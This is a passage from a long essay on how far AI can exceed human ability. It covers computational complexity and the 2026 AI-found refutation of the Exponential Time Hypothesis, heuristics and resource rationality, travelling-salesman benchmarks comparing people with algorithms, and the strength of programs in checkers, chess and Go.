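A person who checks one setting a second for an eight-hour day can try every setting of 14 switches. The computer in the table checks about three billion billion times as many settings but handles only about five times as many switches. So on this task there is enormous room above human ability in speed, but only modest room in the size of problem that can be solved.

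Better methods can do far more than better hardware. A computer would have to be about 4 × 10^37 times faster to try every setting of 201 switches in a day. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes his own earlier claim that, if P and NP differ, better solutions to some problems "will come from additional hardware resources not higher intelligence". This seems wrong for 3-SAT, because finding the method that needs only 1.3^n steps took intelligence.

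### Walsh's argument

The AI researcher Toby Walsh made the best-known version of the complexity argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he disputed the idea that machine intelligence will grow exponentially once machines can improve themselves. "Even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity," he wrote. For example, if computers double in speed every two years, a program that tries every setting of a row of on/off switches can handle one more switch every two years. A program that can check every order of 30 deliveries could handle only 33 if it ran a million times faster.

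Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought that computational complexity would limit what it could do on many problems.

He also argued that heuristics have limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence couldn't find good approximate solutions to some problems. He was anticipating the objection that AI systems mostly use heuristics and don't need perfect answers.

Suppose you set every switch by tossing a coin. A rule about three different switches fails only when all three are wrong, which happens one time in eight, so on average you satisfy 87.5% of the rules. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even 88% on every list, even if every list has some setting that satisfies all the rules. In that case, a superintelligence limited to polynomial time couldn't guarantee much more than coin tossing achieves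 on average.

Another example is placing cameras on street corners so that every street has a camera on at least one end. A simple method is to pick a street with no camera, put one at each end, and repeat. This never uses more than twice the minimum number of cameras, because the streets it picks share no corners and each needs at least one camera. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can guarantee at most 1.99 times the minimum unless P = NP. An AI system at OpenAI proved the conjecture in 2026, as Gasarch discusses in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Walsh's point about heuristics therefore has stronger support than when he made it.

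People still argue from complexity. The investor Keith Adams, in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), prefers to judge what AI can and cannot do by hardness rather than intelligence, because hardness has a technical definition.

### Why the limits leave room above people

The longest reply to this argument is *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, who thinks every step of it is doubtful or false. On this argument, most tasks that matter are computationally hard, so anyone can solve only small cases of them. The best possible agent would therefore solve only slightly larger cases than people do, gain only slightly more by it, and change the world only slightly.

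The first step wrongly assumes that the worst case is typical. Branwen cites a planning program that converted one task into a satisfiability problem with 19.89 million true-or-false variables and 70 million constraints, and solved it in 14.5 seconds. Trying every combination of values would have been infeasible, but the problem came from a practical task and had a structure that the program could exploit. Many tasks also don't need an exact answer. Delivery firms, for example, manage well with routes that are nearly the shortest.

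A commenter on the essay who studies complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, accepts most of these caveats but points out that many problems really are hard in practice, and that theory often explains why. Cryptography depends on problems that are hard to solve for typical keys, since a code that was secure only in the worst case would be useless. So *10 quick takes about AGI* seems to go too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical use for understanding the limits of AI. Knowing that a problem is NP-complete is a good reason to expect difficulty, though not enough to rule out success.

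The limits also apply to people, which matters more for headroom. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that if P and NP differ, this plausibly restricts human brains just as much as computers. He adds that to defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us" and have better imperfect heuristics than ours. A limit on both people and machines lowers the best possible performance, but doesn't show that people are close to it. If neither people nor any feasible machine can make progress on a task, there is no headroom on that task, but there may still be plenty on others.

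Yampolskiy argues that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also suggests that quantum computers could avoid many of the limits, but they would probably help less than this implies. For n switches, the standard quantum search method would take about 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n. It could therefore handle twice as many switches in the same number of steps, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially.

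Small advantages can also have large effects. Branwen's examples include a shipping company that plans its routes 1% or 2% better than its rivals. If the company earns $100 million and spends $97 million, cutting its costs by 2% would save $1.94 million and raise its $3 million profit by about 65%. The company could then spend the extra money on growing, and the advantage would compound. But rivals might copy its methods, and the advantage would then disappear.

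Ramez Naam, one of the writers Branwen answers, applied the complexity argument to the design of AI itself. Suppose the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. If a team at level 1 built an AI at level 2, that AI could design a mind only of level √2, or about 1.41. This is about 70% of the AI's own level, so progress would stop. Branwen points out that the AI could match its own level by copying itself. Naam's model also holds the amount of computation fixed, whereas a successful AI could probably obtain more. But if each improvement takes more work than the last, progress could still be slow.

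Branwen believes that any one of these objections is enough to defeat the argument, which is fair because the argument needs all its steps. But defeating it shows only that complexity theory hasn't ruled out a lot of headroom, not that the headroom exists.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, defenders of the complexity argument could also cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a widely used conjecture about 3-SAT that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. According to ETH, there is some number c above zero such that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Trying every setting corresponds to a c of 1. The 1985 method lowered this to 0.69, and a method that takes 1.3^n steps lowers it to 0.38. If ETH were true, no method could lower it below some fixed number above zero.

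Researchers valued ETH because it implies that many other problems are hard. For example, it implies that trying every group is essentially the best way to find groups of mutual friends. But the evidence for such conjectures was always indirect. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from 2024 on why people believe several of them, including that P and NP differ. One reason was that many people had looked for fast methods and failed, which he called worth noting but not mathematical evidence. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in some of the stronger assumptions, including a stronger version of ETH, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

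On 16 October 2026, an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude found an algorithm that refutes ETH. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), it had no human input and produced 14 million tokens of output, roughly the length of 100 long novels. An internal OpenAI model independently found a similar result, which OpenAI announced first, on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Both companies produced versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

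Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For n switches and m rules it is

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

The O's stand for constants that don't depend on n or m. The first factor is polynomial and matters much less than the second. In the second, the fraction log log n / √(log n) plays the role of c. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive lower bound that ETH could set on c.

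It shrinks extremely slowly, however. The table uses logarithms to base 2 and takes the unknown constant in the exponent to be 1.

| Number of switches | Fraction |
|---|---|
| 2^16, or 65,536 | 4/4 = 1 |
| 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 2^256, or about 10^77 | 8/16 = 0.5 |
| 2^1,024, or about 10^308 | 10/32 = 0.31 |
| 2^65,536 | 16/256 = 0.06 |

Even with 10^80 switches, about the number of atoms in the observable universe, the fraction would still be above the older 1.3^n method's 0.38.

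In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the Vienna computer scientist Stefan Szeider (2026) used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does better than trying every setting. The version with the running time above needs at least 2^131,071 switches or rules, a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the main text of OpenAI's paper has an even higher threshold of 2^(10^10) switches. No computer could store an input large enough for either version to save any work.

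In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow likewise expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical programs for these problems already use. That method guesses positions for some switches and, when it reaches a contradiction, adds a rule to avoid repeating the mistake. It has no comparable worst-case guarantee, but it often works very well.

Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simplified versions of OpenAI's proof within days. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise ideas, but say the main ideas were their own. OpenAI had also asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to organise checks of its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the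 hypothesis. According to Xu, Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read. The simpler proofs fit Deutsch's view that people can come to understand what a machine discovers, though in this case people had help from machines.

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) matters here mainly because experts had relied for 27 years on a limit that turned out not to exist. It is also some evidence that there is room to surpass the best experts at inventing algorithms, although many of them had spent more effort deriving consequences from ETH than trying to refute it. But anyone who had used ETH to predict what computers could do in practice would not have been wrong, because the algorithm that refutes it is useless on any input that could exist.

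The result also does not carry over to the rest of NP. Fortnow notes that it gives no faster way to find the shortest route through n stops, which still takes about 2^n steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT does not help, because the translation needs too many switches. A simple version has a switch for each combination of a stop and a place in the order, so 30 stops need at least 900 switches. Even with only 900, the fraction in the exponent would have to be below 1/30 to beat 2^30 steps. The hardness results that people derived from ETH may also still be true, even though they now lack that support.

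### Whether P equals NP

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. He believes that it requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. This is an expert's opinion, but such forecasts are hard. He says that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs within five years.

The refutation of ETH is a reason to be less confident that P and NP differ, because part of the evidence for both conjectures was that many people had looked for a fast method and failed. The drop in confidence should be small, since a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would have to be vastly faster than the new algorithm, and a result from November supports the view that P and NP differ.

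That result concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. A polynomial-time method exists for determinants of any size, but in the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no formula-like procedure built from additions and multiplications can do the same for permanents. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of this conjecture on 23 November. AI systems had thus refuted one conjectured limit and proved another within about a month. Researchers had long regarded Valiant's conjecture as a warm-up for proving that P and NP differ.

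The new limit, like the new algorithm, has little bearing on problems of practical size. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least like exp((log n)^(4/3)), up to a constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1, the limit for a grid with 1,000 rows is only about a million operations, which is how many it takes just to read the numbers in the grid. The best known method takes about 2^1,000. Nearly everyone expects the true figure to be much closer to 2^1,000 than to a million, but nobody has proved it.

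Even a proof that P = NP might change little in practice. A method that takes n^10 steps is polynomial, but for n = 1,000 it takes 10^30 steps, while an exponential method that takes 1.01^n steps takes only about 21,000. Fortnow also says that, apart from breaking codes, he is running out of real-world problems that still need P = NP, because other methods now do so well. If he is right, complexity rules out very little of what anyone would want an AI to do. But where existing methods already come close to the best possible answer, a more intelligent machine could do only slightly better.

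## Practical strategies and how far they can be improved

A doctor making a diagnosis, a driver joining a motorway and a program planning deliveries all rely on heuristics, because finding an exact answer would take too long. Writers draw opposite conclusions from this about how far AI could exceed human cognitive ability.

Some conclude that there must be plenty of room to improve on human strategies. Evolution keeps a strategy that beats the alternatives that happened to arise, and a habit tends to survive if it causes no obvious harm. Survival therefore doesn't show that a strategy is the best, and a machine with a better one could overtake people and still be far from optimal. Others conclude that there may be hardly any room, because a strategy that has lasted for thousands of generations could already be about as good as any other that uses the same resources.

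Both can be right about the same task, since the best strategy for a person may be a poor one for a computer that can think with fewer resources.

### Good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research, objected to theories in which people always choose the best option. He argued for bounded rationality, which *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes as judging decisions in light of a person's surroundings and limited mental resources. Simon thought people often satisfice, meaning they decide what would be good enough, look at options one at a time, and take the first that qualifies.

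Suppose you are looking for a flat. Each flat is worth between 0 and 100 points to you, with every value equally likely, and each viewing takes 2 points' worth of time and effort. If you take the first flat worth at least 80, you will see five on average. The one you take will be worth about 90, or 80 after subtracting 10 for the viewings. If you saw 50 flats and took the best, it would be worth about 98, but you would have to subtract 100 for the viewings.

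In this case 80 is also the best possible threshold. If you already have a flat worth r, the next one beats it with probability (100 − r)/100, by (100 − r)/2 points on average, so

expected gain from another viewing = (100 − r)²/200

At r = 80 the gain is 2 points, equal to the points deducted for a viewing. Simon thought that people, instead of doing this calculation, raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when the search goes badly.

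Now suppose a program loses only 0.02 points for each flat it assesses. Its best threshold is 98, it looks at 50 flats on average, and it ends up with one worth about 99. After subtracting the points lost to searching, it has 98 to your 80. Nobody who loses as many points per flat as you do could have done better on average, but there was still room to improve by 18 points. Half of that improvement came from searching, which took 1 point instead of 10. The other half came from the flat, which was 9 points better and could never have been more than 10 points better, because the scale stops at 100.

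### The cost of thinking

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this kind of trade-off into a general theory called resource rationality. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives their measure, which in simplified notation is

RR(h, E, B) = E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ)]

Here h is a heuristic, the E in the brackets on the left is the environment, and B is the brain that runs the heuristic. The other E's are averages over what might happen. The utility u is how much the person values the result, t is the time spent thinking, and ρ is the mental resources that the heuristic ties up. The cost is whatever else the person could have done with that time and those resources. The best heuristic is the one with the highest RR among those the brain can run.

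On this view, some apparent errors are a sensible result of saving effort. For example, people who start an estimate from a number they have just heard tend to stay too close to it. Suppose a person's first guess is off by 64, each round of thought halves the error, and a round is worth the effort only if it reduces the error by more than 3. The person should stop after four rounds, with an error of 4, because a fifth would reduce it by only 2. A machine should continue if it needs so little effort per round that a reduction of 2 is worthwhile.

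*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes this method as deriving people's strategies from the assumption that the brain makes optimal use of its finite resources, so the method can't show that people are already as good as their brains allow. If researchers can also choose the penalty for thinking, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. A fairer test is to fix the penalty in advance and compare people with other strategies on the same measure. The paper does this for planning by scoring people, standard algorithms and machine-discovered strategies on their expected reward minus a penalty for computation.

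There is also direct evidence that people can find much better strategies for the brains they have. In 1980 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues described a student who could at first repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After about 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, mainly because he had learned to group the digits as running times, ages and dates. A defender of resource rationality can reply that hardly anyone needs this skill enough to practice for 230 hours. That seems right, but a computer program needs almost no practice to have the skill once somebody has written it.

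### Keeping the problem small

Under the tractable cognition thesis, a stricter standard that the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij applies to theories of the mind, people can only have mental abilities whose computations a brain could finish in a realistic time. If the computation in a theory of how people understand a sentence or draw an analogy would take longer than that, the theory must be wrong or incomplete, even if it fits small laboratory tasks well.

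Some researchers took tractable to mean polynomial time. Van Rooij thinks this excludes too much, because a problem that is hard in general can be easy whenever some feature of it stays small. Suppose you have 200 wedding guests, you know which pairs will quarrel, and you want to leave out at most ten people so that no quarrelling pair remains. This is the same problem as placing cameras on street corners, with guests as corners and quarrels as streets. There are about 2 × 10^16 ways to choose ten guests. But at least one guest from each quarrelling pair has to go, so you can pick any such pair, try leaving out each of the two, and repeat. After ten removals you have at most 2^10, or 1,024, lists to check, however many guests you started with. With a limit of 40 removals, there could be a trillion lists.

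Van Rooij also warns against the reply that people cope with hard problems by using heuristics. Finding a good approximate answer can be as hard as finding the exact one, as Håstad's result on 3-SAT shows. When a quick heuristic works well, the situations people face must have some structure that helps it, and a good theory should identify that structure.

If the thesis is right, people are good at a task partly because the usual cases are easy, and there may be little room to improve on their answers in those cases. A machine's advantage would be in cases people can't handle. In an hour, a person checking one guest list a second could deal with up to 11 removals, while a computer checking a billion a second could deal with up to 41.

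### Simple rules against complex models

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes the idea that heuristics are second best. He has collected cases in which a simple rule that ignores most of the information predicts better than a complex model that uses all of it.

His best-known rule is called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, you go through a list of clues, starting with the most reliable, such as whether a city is a national capital or has a team in the top football league. You base your guess on the first clue that separates the two cities. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every clue, on 20 data sets on topics from house prices to school drop-out rates. Regression was right more often on the cases used to set it up, by 77% to 75%. On new cases, take-the-best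 was right more often, by 71% to 68%.

Studies of companies have found similar results. Managers at a clothing retailer assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months was not coming back. In 2008 Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim tested this rule against a much more complex statistical model. The managers' rule classified 83% of customers correctly and the model 75%. At an airline, a similar rule classified 77% correctly and the model 74%. At an online CD shop, the rule and the model did equally well.

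Investors can also use a simple rule and divide their money equally among all the available assets. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated methods in 2009, and none was consistently better. They estimated that a standard method for choosing the best mixture of 50 assets would need about 500 years of monthly data before it could be expected to do better than equal division.

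The usual explanation for all of these results is a formula from statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and what a method would predict on average over many samples of data. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A simple rule often has more bias, because it leaves things out, but less variance, because it has fewer quantities to estimate.

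Suppose a chain of ten bakeries wants to estimate how many loaves each shop sells on an average day. A shop's true average typically differs from the chain's by 3 loaves, and its sales on a single day typically differ from its own true average by 10. The chain could use each shop's own average so far, which has no bias but has a variance of 100 divided by the number of days. It could instead use the average of all ten shops for every shop, which has a tenth of the variance but adds a squared bias of 9. Or it could mix the two in the best proportions. The table shows the expected squared error of each estimate, leaving out the noise in future sales.

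| Days of records | Each shop's own average | Average of all ten shops | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 11 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 2 | 9.2 | 1.7 |

Ignoring the differences between the shops works better with five days of records, but much worse with 50. So a simple rule that suits people with little experience may be a poor choice for a machine with access to millions of cases.

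The mixture does better than both in every row. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love found much the same in 2018 with take-the-best and a similar rule. They proved that both rules lie at one extreme of a broader family of statistical methods and ordinary regression lies at the other. Methods in between predicted better than either extreme in all their simulations. Gigerenzer is right that a more complicated method can easily be worse, and his results should make us doubt that a cleverer machine would always predict much better than an experienced manager. But a simple rule that beats one complex model may still lose to another.

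### Strategies that suit human limits

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that much of human thinking is a response to limits on time, computation and communication. Nobody learns from even a million hours of experience, each person has one brain of fixed capacity, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Machines don't necessarily share these limits, so a strategy that is excellent for people may be unnecessary for machines.

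Limited time explains why people learn quickly from few examples. People who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long enough to see them. AI developers can usually get more data instead. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion words and pieces of words, which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. But some fields, such as cosmology, have little data, and a machine would need to learn efficiently there too.

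Limited time also affects how much it makes sense to experiment. Suppose an unfamiliar side road has a 1% chance of saving a driver five minutes and will otherwise add three. Trying it once adds 2.92 minutes on average. The chance of finding a shortcut saves an average of 0.05 minutes on each later trip, so the experiment makes sense only if there will be at least 59 later trips. A tourist with ten trips left should stay on the main road. A fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis that share what they learn should try the side road, even if each taxi will pass it only once more. Both choices are best for the situation, but only the fleet would find the shortcut if it exists.

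People break problems into subgoals because their computation is limited. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube, for example, work through intermediate stages using a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences. They need about 50 moves, although every position can be solved in 20 or fewer. Griffiths points out that the human method fits in a short booklet, while the shortest solutions have little structure and come from a huge lookup table. He argues that a solver with enough computation could plan all the way to the end without subgoals.

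In practice, machines rarely have enough computation for that. The cube has about 43 billion billion positions, and the programs people run at home don't store a solution for each. A popular method by Herbert Kociemba first brings the cube into one of about 20 billion positions that can be solved without quarter turns of four of the six faces, then solves it from there. It usually finds a solution of about 20 moves within seconds. Reaching one of those positions is also a subgoal, but a person looking at the cube probably wouldn't notice it. So machines may still divide up a problem as people do, but into much larger pieces.

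People need teaching because their communication is limited, which is also part of the reason they need language and organisations that let individuals specialise. Machines that can copy and pool what they have learned could do without some of this, although they would still need language to work with people.

### The travelling salesman

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits a set of places and returns to the start. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. It is one of the few tasks on which researchers have measured people, simple rules, sophisticated heuristics and exact methods on the same scale.

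People are surprisingly good at finding short routes when they can see the places as dots on a screen. *A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem* (Best, 2005) reports that their routes were on average 1.7% longer than the shortest possible for 10 random cities and 5.0% longer for 30. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues gave 40 people problems with up to 120 cities. Beyond 70 cities, their routes levelled off at about 11% longer than the shortest the researchers' program could find. Each extra city took them only about 1.7 seconds, roughly a third of it spent moving the mouse.

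Nobody could consider more than a tiny fraction of the possible routes at that speed. People seem to find a route mainly by eye. *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes* (Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people see clusters of dots, form a rough overall route, and then refine it locally. In Best's experiments, people did not improve significantly on a second block of problems, which suggests that they were using a skill they already had.

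The simplest computer method, nearest neighbour, always goes to the closest unvisited city. It starts well but skips awkward cities and has to make long trips back for them. For a million cities, it is guaranteed only to find a route at most 10.5 times the shortest length, but on random maps its routes are about 22% too long.

In the early 1970s, Lin and Kernighan published a much better heuristic in *An Effective Heuristic Algorithm for the Traveling-Salesman Problem*. It starts with a complete route and improves it. The basic step is to remove two links and reconnect the pieces the other way round, which can shorten any route that crosses itself. The method chains several of these steps and lets the route get longer temporarily if that may lead to a shorter one. To save time, a typical version considers only links to each city's 20 or so nearest neighbours and never removes a link it has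 just added. Johnson and McGeoch (1997), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, call it the champion heuristic from 1973 to about 1989.

The table compares these methods. Johnson and McGeoch measured routes against a lower bound about 0.7% below the length of the shortest route, and the table's figures are adjusted for this. Their running times are for a computer from the 1990s. The last two rows come from a problem with real walking times, described below.

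| Solver | Cities | Longer than the shortest route by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 1.7% | 15 seconds |
| People | 30 | 5.0% | 52 seconds |
| People | 100 | about 11% | 3 minutes |
| Nearest neighbour | 100 | about 25% | under 0.01 seconds |
| Nearest neighbour | 1,000,000 | about 22% | 2 minutes |
| Lin–Kernighan | 100 | about 0.8% | 0.06 seconds |
| Lin–Kernighan | 1,000,000 | about 1.3% | 44 minutes |
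| A modern descendant of Lin–Kernighan | 81,998 | 0.09% | about an hour |
| Exact method | 81,998 | 0% | 3 months |

At 100 cities, no intelligence could shorten the human route by more than about a tenth. Lin–Kernighan achieves most of that reduction, about 3,000 times as fast as a person, on a computer that is now obsolete. AI can therefore improve only slightly on people in route length, and heuristics already achieve nearly all of that improvement. It can surpass people by a very large margin in speed and in the number of cities it can handle.

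The exact result is a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. There are about 2 × 10^367,308 possible tours, but the team could rule out nearly all of them without examining them. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* explains how. The program may assign a fraction to each road instead of either using it or leaving it out. This makes the problem much easier, and since ordinary tours are still allowed, the length of the shortest fractional solution is a lower limit on the length of any real tour. The program then adds constraints that every real tour satisfies, which raises the limit step by step. When the limit reaches the length of a known tour, no shorter tour can exist.

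Finding the shortest tour was far quicker than proving that it was the shortest. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist in Denmark, had a tour within about an hour of receiving the data. It was less than four hours longer than the shortest possible tour, a walk of 178 days. The next day he combined 47 tours into one that turned out to be the shortest. The proof took three months and used the equivalent of 44 years of computing on a single processor core. If people kept up their usual pace and accuracy on such a large problem, which nobody has tested, they would need about 39 hours without a break, and their tour would be nearly 20 days longer than the shortest.

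Heuristics come close to the optimum even on still larger problems, where nobody can find it. The University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* lists a tour of 1.33 billion stars that is at most 0.38% longer than the shortest possible tour. A person who took 1.7 seconds per star would need about 72 years to draw any route through them.

People also lose much of their advantage when they can't rely on vision. They do worse if the stated distances don't match the picture, and a long table of distances would give them no picture to work from. Some computer heuristics also do worse when the distances don't come from a map. When Johnson and McGeoch used random distances instead, the nearest neighbour heuristic produced routes for 100 cities that were more than twice the shortest length, while Lin–Kernighan's were still only about 1% too long. People therefore get close to the optimum on maps partly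 because that form of the problem suits human vision.

A few per cent can still be worth a lot of money. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes a Polish warehouse with over 17,700 locations from which workers collect goods. Its routing program had chosen each step by what looked best at the time. AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system that writes and tests programs, found rules that were 10.4% more efficient, which at full scale would save more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Klimowicz works for the warehouse company and Nawalgaria for Google, so both had an interest in a good result. AlphaEvolve also scored its candidates on only 60 tours, so the rules it found may suit those tours better than others. But the warehouse now uses the new rules, and people can read and change them.

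### Better search and more search

The travelling-salesman results also show what extra computation achieves without a better method. Johnson and McGeoch tried simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a route and sometimes accepts ones that lengthen it. With 100 cities, a basic version took 20,000 times as long as Lin–Kernighan and found slightly better routes, about 0.6% too long instead of 0.8%. Running Lin–Kernighan 100 times from different starting routes and keeping the best result took only 70 times as long as one run and reduced the excess to about 0.2%.

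Exact methods have improved in a similar way. In 2018 the Waterloo team needed about 250 years of processor time to solve a tour of 49,687 British pubs, and split the problem into 557,271 parts. The Korean tour has 65% more stops but needed less than a fifth of the processor time and only 2,121 parts, largely because the team put more effort into choosing each split. The team warns that it may have been lucky with this example, and it can't run enough large trials to find out.

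Genewein and colleagues think the same is true of AI in general. They note that, outside toy problems, giving more computation to a brute-force search fails in virtually every field, including chess. So even if search is central to intelligence, more computation doesn't automatically produce more intelligence. Most progress has come from searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions, heuristics and simplified models that leave fewer possibilities to examine, and quick estimates of how promising each one is. Extra hardware still helps, because it can run the search for better methods, as it did in the warehouse, and can run larger models, which can store solutions and reuse them.

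## How far machines have passed people in games, mathematics and paid work

Researchers can calculate how far a person's solution to many delivery-route problems is from the best possible one. Few other skills can be measured this way, but board games come close. People and programs play by the same rules, ratings compare their strength, and we know the result of perfect play in one popular game.

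### Checkers, chess and Go

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers, or draughts, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They needed to examine only about 10^14 of the game's roughly 5 × 10^20 possible positions, or one in five million. They first worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces. They then showed that from the start, each side can always reach one of those positions without losing. Their program, Chinook, can no longer lose to any opponent, including any future program.

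The best human player, Marion Tinsley, was already close to this ceiling. He lost only seven games in a 45-year career. Two of those losses were to Chinook in their 1992 match, in which he won four games and drew 33. A casual player would lose nearly every game to either of them, so checkers had a lot of room above the median adult but very little above the best expert.

Even in a solved game, programs have some room to improve, for example in how often they beat weak opponents. A program that only avoids losing may draw with a weak player, whereas one that modelled people's habits could steer that player towards positions where people tend to make mistakes.

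Chess has around 5 × 10^44 possible positions, far too many to solve the game by exhaustive search. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, has a rating of about 2,840, while the best engines, such as Stockfish, are rated about 3,650. If both ratings were on the same scale, the Elo formula would predict that Carlsen scores about one point in every 107 games, for example from two draws and 105 losses. But the scales don't match exactly, because engines earn their ratings against other engines and hardly ever play serious games against people.

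It is harder to say how far the engines are from perfect play. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared players' ratings with the size of their mistakes and extended the trend to a player who makes none, who would be rated about 3,600 on the human scale. Today's engines have ratings above that, but no player can be better than perfect, so engine and human ratings are only loosely comparable.

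Draws offer another way to estimate how far chess engines are from perfect play. Strong engines draw nearly all their games from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers usually make them start from lopsided openings. An engine that drew 98% of its games with a perfect player and lost the rest would be rated only seven points lower than the perfect player. The real gap may be larger, because a perfect player might set harder problems than other engines do.

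Difficult chess positions show much more room above human ability. Programmers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, including a win that takes 549 moves against the best defence, which no grandmaster could find at the board. Handicaps also reveal a gap that draws can hide. A version of the engine Leela that starts without one of its knights has beaten grandmasters in fast games, even though a grandmaster who started a knight down against an equal opponent would almost always lose.

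Go ratings can spread out more, because the usual rules include a half point that makes draws impossible. Shin Jin-seo, the top human player, is rated about 3,850 on a popular list. In 2017 Google DeepMind rated its program AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on a slightly different scale. AlphaGo Zero had won all 100 of its games against the version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Go players also use handicap stones, which give the weaker player extra moves at the start. Before AI, professionals often guessed that they would need three or four stones for an even game against a perfect player. In 2018 the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, and won in 77 moves. That suggests the old guess was reasonable or a little too low, but nobody knows how many stones the best programs would need against a perfect player.

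A machine can be far better than any person in ordinary play and still have major weaknesses that ordinary games don't expose. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found that KataGo often fails to detect when a large ring of its own stones is about to be captured. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned to exploit this weakness and, without a computer's help, won 14 out of 15 games against a top program in 2023.

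### How long the human range took to cross

*The range of human intelligence*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, estimates how long machines took to go from modest to top human ability. AI Impacts says the page may be out of date.

| Task | Stretch of the human range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | From a rating of 1,300 to 2,800 | About 40 years |
| Checkers | From a respectable amateur to one of the best players ever | About 40 years |
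| Go | Most of the range | About 25 years |
| *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz | From a lower-level champion to past the best champion | 2 or 3 years |

The *Jeopardy!* figure covers only the top of the human range. AI Impacts would be surprised if a beginner were less than four times as far away. At four times the distance, crossing the whole range would take at least a decade.

These times count against Yudkowsky's view that everyone from the "village idiot" to Einstein fits into a narrow band that AI might cross very quickly. In games at least, programs took decades to cross it.

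AI Impacts leaves aside how far the scale of ability extends above people, but chess offers a hint. Programs gained about 38 rating points a year until they reached the level of human champions. Between 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and 2026, they gained roughly another 850 points, or 29 a year, despite frequent draws. If progress became much harder just above the best person, we would expect a sharper slowdown.

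The differences between people are also weak evidence about how far ability can go beyond the human range. Each generation has new harmful mutations, so some people would do worse than others even if the best human brains were very hard to improve. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but an engineer couldn't infer from this whether a better machine would be difficult to build.

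We shouldn't expect AI to take decades to cross the range of human ability in every task. The time depends on how much money, computing power and talent go into the task, and most of the examples are board games from a period when AI had little of any of these.

### Mathematics in 2026

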